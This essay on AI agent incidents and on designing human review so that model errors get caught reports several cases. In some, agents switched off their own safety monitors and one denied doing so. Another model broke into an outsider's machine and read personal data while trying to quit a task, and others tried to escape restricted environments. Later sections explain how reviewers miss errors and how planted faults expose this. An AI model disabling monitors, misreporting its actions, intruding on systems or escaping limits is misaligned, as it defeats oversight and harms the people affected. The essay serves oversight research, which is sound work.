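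Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI's model learned it that way.

Investigators can rerun an incident only if someone has kept the model and a full record of its situation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting systems don't collect enough information to explain what agents do. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the worst ones.

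### Agents that switched off monitoring

The two cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent with instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat application switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

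OpenAI said the agents might have treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, which could be "benign" over-persistence (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It did not count the incidents among its most severe (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). But it said it had no satisfying explanation, and it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

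All three readings remain possible. The first agent may have thought that the ban on messages covered alerts, and the second may have dropped the monitor without noticing, along with other code it didn't think it needed. Either agent may instead have knowingly weakened a safeguard to finish sooner. Or the agents may have been avoiding observation for its own sake.

OpenAI may have rerun these tasks, but any results had not settled the matter when it published. An investigator could rerun the first task with a note that the ban on messages doesn't apply to security alerts. If the agent then left the alerts on, it had most likely misunderstood the ban. In the second task, the investigator could replace the monitor with a harmless component that is just as much trouble to keep, such as a counter of how often the program runs. If the agent removed the counter as often as the monitor, it was probably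 removing whatever got in its way. It would be much more worrying if the agent removed only the monitor.

The denial needs its own test. The investigator could return to the moment before the denial, show the agent a list of its changes, and ask again. If the agent then admitted removing the monitor, it might have lost track of what it had done the first time it was asked. If it still denied removing the monitor, forgetfulness would be a poor explanation.

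### When the familiar explanation is right

An AI agent's conduct can be dangerous even when the familiar human explanation for it is correct. This is easy to overlook because people often find a wrongdoer less alarming once they understand the motive. In the fourth incident that Anthropic examined, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. Anyone might sympathize with a worker who was given an impossible job and couldn't resign, but that sympathy doesn't make the intrusion less serious.

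A reckless agent can also do more harm than a reckless employee. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and every copy of a model shares its tendencies. The research model eventually stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name. When the researchers reran that moment, however, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further group of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of its stopping within 100 actions would be:

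1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ = 43%

If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

This recklessness also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that the model couldn't finish within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did. But in a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, down from 82% for Mythos 5. It did so only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated, so the figure may overstate the danger in real use.

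Knowing that the cause was over-persistence did suggest a remedy. Anthropic now makes more use of impossible training tasks, where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it doubted their quality and partly because employees found the model trained without them more usable. It has since called leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

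## Choosing how to make a model's errors catchable

Better training rarely removes all of a model's errors, so a developer or overseer has to decide how people will catch the rest. They could try to make the errors more human-like, correct the strange ones automatically, allow for the errors reviewers miss, or make a strange pattern of errors easy for reviewers to learn. To compare these designs, they need to know how many errors would get past review under each, and how much harm those errors would do.

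### Counting the errors that get through

In an invented example, two models each do the same 1,000 tasks. Model A makes 60 strange errors, spread evenly over the tasks. Ordinary review catches 80% of them and misses 12. Model B makes 40 human-like errors, which are harder to spot, so review catches only half and misses 20. Model B is more accurate, but an organization that used it would release more errors.

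Now suppose the organization has a strict check that catches 90% of errors but can run it on only 200 of the tasks. It chooses the 200 that people find hardest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 200 hardest tasks | 12 | 30 |
| Of these, missed by the strict check | 1.2 | 3 |
| Errors in the other 800 tasks | 48 | 10 |
| Of these, missed by ordinary review | 9.6 | 5 |
| Total that slip through | about 11 | 8 |

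Model B is now the better choice. But if the organization had picked the 200 tasks at random, it would have missed about 17 of B's errors and still about 11 of A's. The resemblance to human errors helps only because the organization moved its checks to the tasks where it expected errors.

Model B's lead is also fragile. It disappears if only 23 of B's 40 errors fall in the hardest tasks, or if reviewers relax on the easy tasks and catch 20% of the errors there instead of 50%. The strict check has to work on human-like errors. If it is a second reader with the same training, who catches 60% of B's errors on the hard tasks, 17 errors get through.

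### Training on human judgements of similarity

The most developed method for making a model more human-like comes from image recognition. An image model represents each picture as a list of numbers and treats pictures with similar numbers as similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that leading models captured fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

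To correct this, the researchers started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the representations of a large image model until its choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled those of people. They then used this "teacher" model to pick the odd one out in ten million new sets of three pictures, far more than people could have labelled, and trained other image models to reproduce its judgements.

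The researchers tested the models before and after the training against a new collection of human answers. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, one standard model agreed with people's majority choice 36% of the time before the training, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and 66% of the time afterwards. The models' uncertainty also became more human. On these broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

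The models also became better at other tasks. When they had to learn a new category from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. One model's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that image models tend to get wrong and people don't.

These are good reasons to use the method, but they aren't evidence about oversight. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how models judge similarity and how often they are right, not whether a person checking their work catches more mistakes. A model that groups lizards with other animals will presumably mistake a lizard for another animal more often than for a fruit. Its errors would then be more like a person's, and perhaps harder to notice. The researchers want models to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections, which is nearly the opposite of aiming for human-like errors.

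An earlier experiment did involve people making decisions. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), people with no medical training judged whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. Beside each X-ray, they saw the healthy example and the pneumonia example that a model rated most similar to it. Participants were right 63.8% of the time when an ordinary model chose the examples, no better than with random examples, and 79.1% of the time when the model had also learned from people's judgements of which X-rays looked alike.

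Participants never saw the model's diagnosis, so they had no model errors to catch, but another part of the experiment suggests how seeing it might have affected them. The researchers showed people the most similar example from the class the model had predicted and the least similar one from the other class, which nudged them towards the model's answer. Their accuracy was 77.0% with the ordinary model and 90.0% with the human-compatible one. The nudge helped because the model was usually right, and Liu and colleagues warn that it could lead to over-reliance when the model is wrong. Using a model that represents cases as people do can give a reviewer better explanations, but those explanations can also mislead her more effectively.

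### Penalizing mistakes that people find unintelligible

No equivalent for language models has been tested as thoroughly, but Schneier and Sanders suggest one. Developers already train these models on human ratings and could penalize less intelligible mistakes more heavily.

A model could reduce its penalty by replacing strange errors with a larger number of plausible ones. Suppose a strange error adds 3 points to the penalty and a plausible one adds 1. A version with 10 strange errors and 20 plausible ones has a penalty of 50. Another version with no strange errors and 45 plausible ones has a penalty of 45, so training favours it even though it makes 45 errors instead of 30. If reviewers catch 80% of strange errors and 50% of plausible ones, as in the example of models A and B, they miss 12 errors from the first version and about 22 from the second.

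A penalty that served oversight would depend on what an error does after review:

penalty = harm if missed × chance that reviewers miss it

With those catch rates and equal harm, the penalty for a plausible error should be two and a half times the penalty for a strange one (0.5 against 0.2), which is the reverse of the proposal. A heavier penalty on strange errors could still make sense if they did more harm, or if people needed to see plausible errors to work out where to check, but a developer would have to measure that first. Human ratings alone won't supply the right penalties, because approval training can't penalize errors that raters miss.

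The closest available test penalized errors according to the harm they could cause. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize seven kinds of skin lesion. They multiplied the usual penalty by 20 when a classifier called a malignant lesion benign, and by 5 when it called a benign one malignant. Mistaking one benign kind for another, or one malignant kind for another, received the usual penalty. One classifier missed 18.2% of malignant lesions, down from 39.4% with a standard training method. However, its overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.1%, so it made about a quarter more errors.

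Many hospitals would accept that exchange, because a missed cancer is much worse than a second examination. But the balance between the penalties mattered a great deal. When the researchers kept the penalty of 20 but removed the extra one for false alarms, the classifier missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions, apparently by calling most lesions malignant. Accuracy doesn't always fall. On prostate tissue, the same type of classifier missed fewer cancers and became more accurate overall, while a second type missed almost none but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy.

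The experiment shows that developers can change which errors a model makes by changing the penalties, though the total number of errors may rise. This was worthwhile for the skin lesions because the penalties were based on how harmful each error was. If they were based on how strange each error was, a developer might lose as much accuracy and end up with errors that were no less harmful and harder to catch.

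### Correcting strange errors with a second model

A developer can also leave the model alone and add a program that corrects its output. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built such a system for the classifiers described earlier, whose errors they called non-human if they confused cats with dogs or benign tissue with malignant. It works in stages:

1. The original classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer and picks the likeliest.
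2. A small second program looks at those probabilities and predicts whether the answer is wrong.
3. If it predicts an error, a third program predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human.
4. The system leaves supposed human-like errors alone. For a supposed non-human error, it switches to the likeliest answer in the opposite group, for instance from the likeliest benign lesion to the likeliest malignant one.

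The correction takes a tenth of a millisecond per image and doesn't require retraining the original classifier. It reduced the total number of non-human errors in all three sets of images, but the total leaves out important details.

| Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat taken for a dog, or dog for a cat | 1,843 | 1,702 |
| Benign skin lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
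| Malignant skin lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Benign prostate tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant prostate tissue called benign | 136 | 115 |

On the skin lesions, non-human errors fell by 34%, and the system correctly diagnosed 64 more images out of about 1,500. But the whole reduction came from fewer false alarms, while missed cancers rose slightly. A clinic that installed the system to avoid missing cancers would have gained nothing from it. On prostate tissue, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fewer missed cancers.

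The system has to predict which answers are wrong, and on the skin lesions about a third of the answers it flagged had been right. A simpler classifier, trained only to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, did nearly as well. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the corrected system, although it could not name the type of lesion.

The method needs a fixed list of answers that fall into two groups, so it doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot. A second language model could look for absurd answers instead, but it may make the same errors as the first. Schneier and Sanders propose asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which suits machines better than people because a person would lose patience. This should work well for errors that a model makes only some of the time, like many of those on Humanity's First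 Exam, but it won't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Automatic correction also changes the reviewer's job. On the skin lesions, the number of human-like errors rose from 94 to 105, partly because the system turned some serious mistakes into milder ones. The researchers reasonably count that as progress, but the errors that reach a reviewer will be harder to notice on average, and she will see fewer absurd ones to remind her that the model can fail. The organization therefore has to measure her catch rate again with the correction in place.

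### Allowing for what reviewers believe

Reviewers who approve bad work usually believe it is good. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as correct information about an event the evaluators wrongly believed they saw. The evaluators did want the hand to grasp the ball. If the developer knew they believed it had, she could reward grasping rather than hovering in front of the ball.

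The theory describes a piece of work by its features, such as whether a program runs and whether it has a security flaw. A reviewer values each feature by some amount, but she can rate only the features she thinks are there:

her rating = sum of (feature as she believes it to be × its value to her)

true value = sum of (feature as it really is × its value to her)

A simplified version of their programming example, with invented numbers, shows how to get from one to the other.

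| Program | What the reviewer believes | Her rating | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, has no flaw | Works, has no flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Works, has a flaw she notices | Works, has a flaw | −3 | −3 |
| Works, has a flaw she misses | Works, has no flaw | 2 | −3 |

Judging by the first two ratings, she takes off 5 points for a security flaw. A developer who knows that the third program has a flaw, and that she missed it, can subtract 5 from her rating and train on −3 instead of 2. Ordinary training on her ratings would teach the model that a hidden flaw doesn't lower its score.

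This works only if she sometimes notices a flaw. If she had missed the flaw in the second program as well, her ratings would be consistent with hating security flaws, not minding them or even liking them. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ratings determine what a reviewer values if the features she believes she sees, across all the work she rates, are varied enough to make up every combination that can really occur. She can be wrong about many individual items, but if she never recognizes a certain kind of problem, her ratings can't be used to tell whether she minds it.

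The idea is promising for errors that a model and its reviewer share. The doctor in the earlier example, who was wrong about two drugs, has surely objected to other dangerous combinations that she did recognize. Her ratings of those combinations show how much she cares about the danger, and a developer could give the same weight to the danger in the prescription she wrongly approved.

It is hard to find out what the reviewer believes. Lang and Forré suggest using one advanced AI model to represent what is in the work and an altered version of it to represent what the reviewer would notice. Developers could instruct the altered version to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in training, which would be less capable and might share the reviewer's blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. Using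 an earlier copy looks especially doubtful for a jagged model, because a less capable version may miss different things than a person would. If developers had a model that reliably found the hidden flaws, they could also just show those flaws to the reviewer.

An organization could try a modest version without any such model. Reviewers would write down a few specific beliefs beside each rating, such as "this program subtracts refunds". When a test or a later complaint proved one of those beliefs false, the organization could correct the affected ratings before anyone trained on them. It would also learn which beliefs its reviewers most often get wrong.

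### Making a strange pattern easy to learn

Model B did well in the example because people knew where to look for its errors. A strange model can have the same advantage. Suppose model C makes 60 strange errors, like model A, but 45 of them fall on the 200 tasks that involve reading an image. If the organization gives those tasks the strict check, it misses 4.5 of the 45 errors there and 3 of the other 15, or 7.5 in total. That is about as few as it misses with model B, even though C makes 50% more errors than B and people might find the image tasks easy.

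In Anthis and colleagues' terms, model C's pattern has clarity but not alignment with what people expect. They propose an experiment that would give some participants explicit information about a tool's errors, but they have not tested whether this helps. The lessons described earlier, about GPT-3.5-turbo's failures, helped people on some subjects and badly misled them on others. A rule like "check everything with an image" should be safer than a description that reviewers have to interpret, because reviewers can see at once whether the rule applies.

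Better still, software can apply the rule by detecting that a task contains an image and sending it to the strict check, so nobody has to remember to do it. A developer can also train the model to hand over a whole category of work. For model C, that would mean giving up 155 correct answers to avoid 45 wrong ones, which is sensible if errors have serious consequences but wasteful if they don't. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend using decision-making AI systems only for work that suits their actual abilities.

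This design requires no theory of how people think and no retraining towards human judgements. Its weakness is that the pattern of errors may change when the model is updated. What people find difficult changes slowly, so if a model's errors followed it closely, people would have less to relearn, provided each new version still followed it. A strange pattern also has to be simple enough to state. If model A's errors are spread evenly, there is no pattern to teach, and the organization needs a check that covers every task.

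### An order of decisions

An assessor can take the decisions in this order:

1. Decide whether the problem is error at all. All of these designs assume that the model is trying to do the job. If the investigation of a failure suggests that it was pursuing something else, the assessor should restrict what the model can do before trying to improve the review of its work.
2. Decide which errors would do serious harm. If nobody can catch those reliably, keep the model away from the tasks where they occur.
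3. Find out where the errors fall, using recent work of the kind the model will do and answers from a source other than the reviewers.
4. Put the strict checks there. If errors follow human difficulty, check the hard tasks. If they follow some other visible feature, send tasks with that feature to the check automatically. If they follow nothing anyone can identify, use tests or repeated questions on every output.
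5. Make sure that the strict check can find errors the reviewers would make themselves.
6. Only then consider changing the model's errors, by retraining it or adding automatic correction. Compare the versions by the harm that gets past review, and not by accuracy or human-likeness alone.
7. Try the whole arrangement with the people who will use it, and repeat the trial when the model changes.

Additions that look helpful can still fail when a person has to judge the model's output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of oversight methods and concludes that it is not easy to meaningfully help people judge the output of an AI they know is usually right.

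Each choice has its own signs of failure:

| Choice | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Human-like errors, with strict checks on hard tasks | Later outcomes reveal errors on easy tasks, or errors that the strict check approved |
| Heavier penalties for strange errors | Complaints about absurd answers fall, but independent tests find as many errors as before, or more |
| Automatic correction | The most harmful kind of error doesn't become rarer, or the system spoils nearly as many right answers as it repairs |
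| Allowing for reviewers' beliefs | Tests find a kind of flaw that no reviewer has ever reported |
| A strange pattern that people can learn | Errors appear outside the category that reviewers were told about, especially after an update |

Reviewers can't see most of these signs in their own results, because they know only about the errors they caught. If they start reporting fewer errors, the model may have improved or they may be missing more. Planting faults can help distinguish the two. If reviewers start catching fewer of the planted faults, the organization should go back to the third step and find out where errors are getting through.
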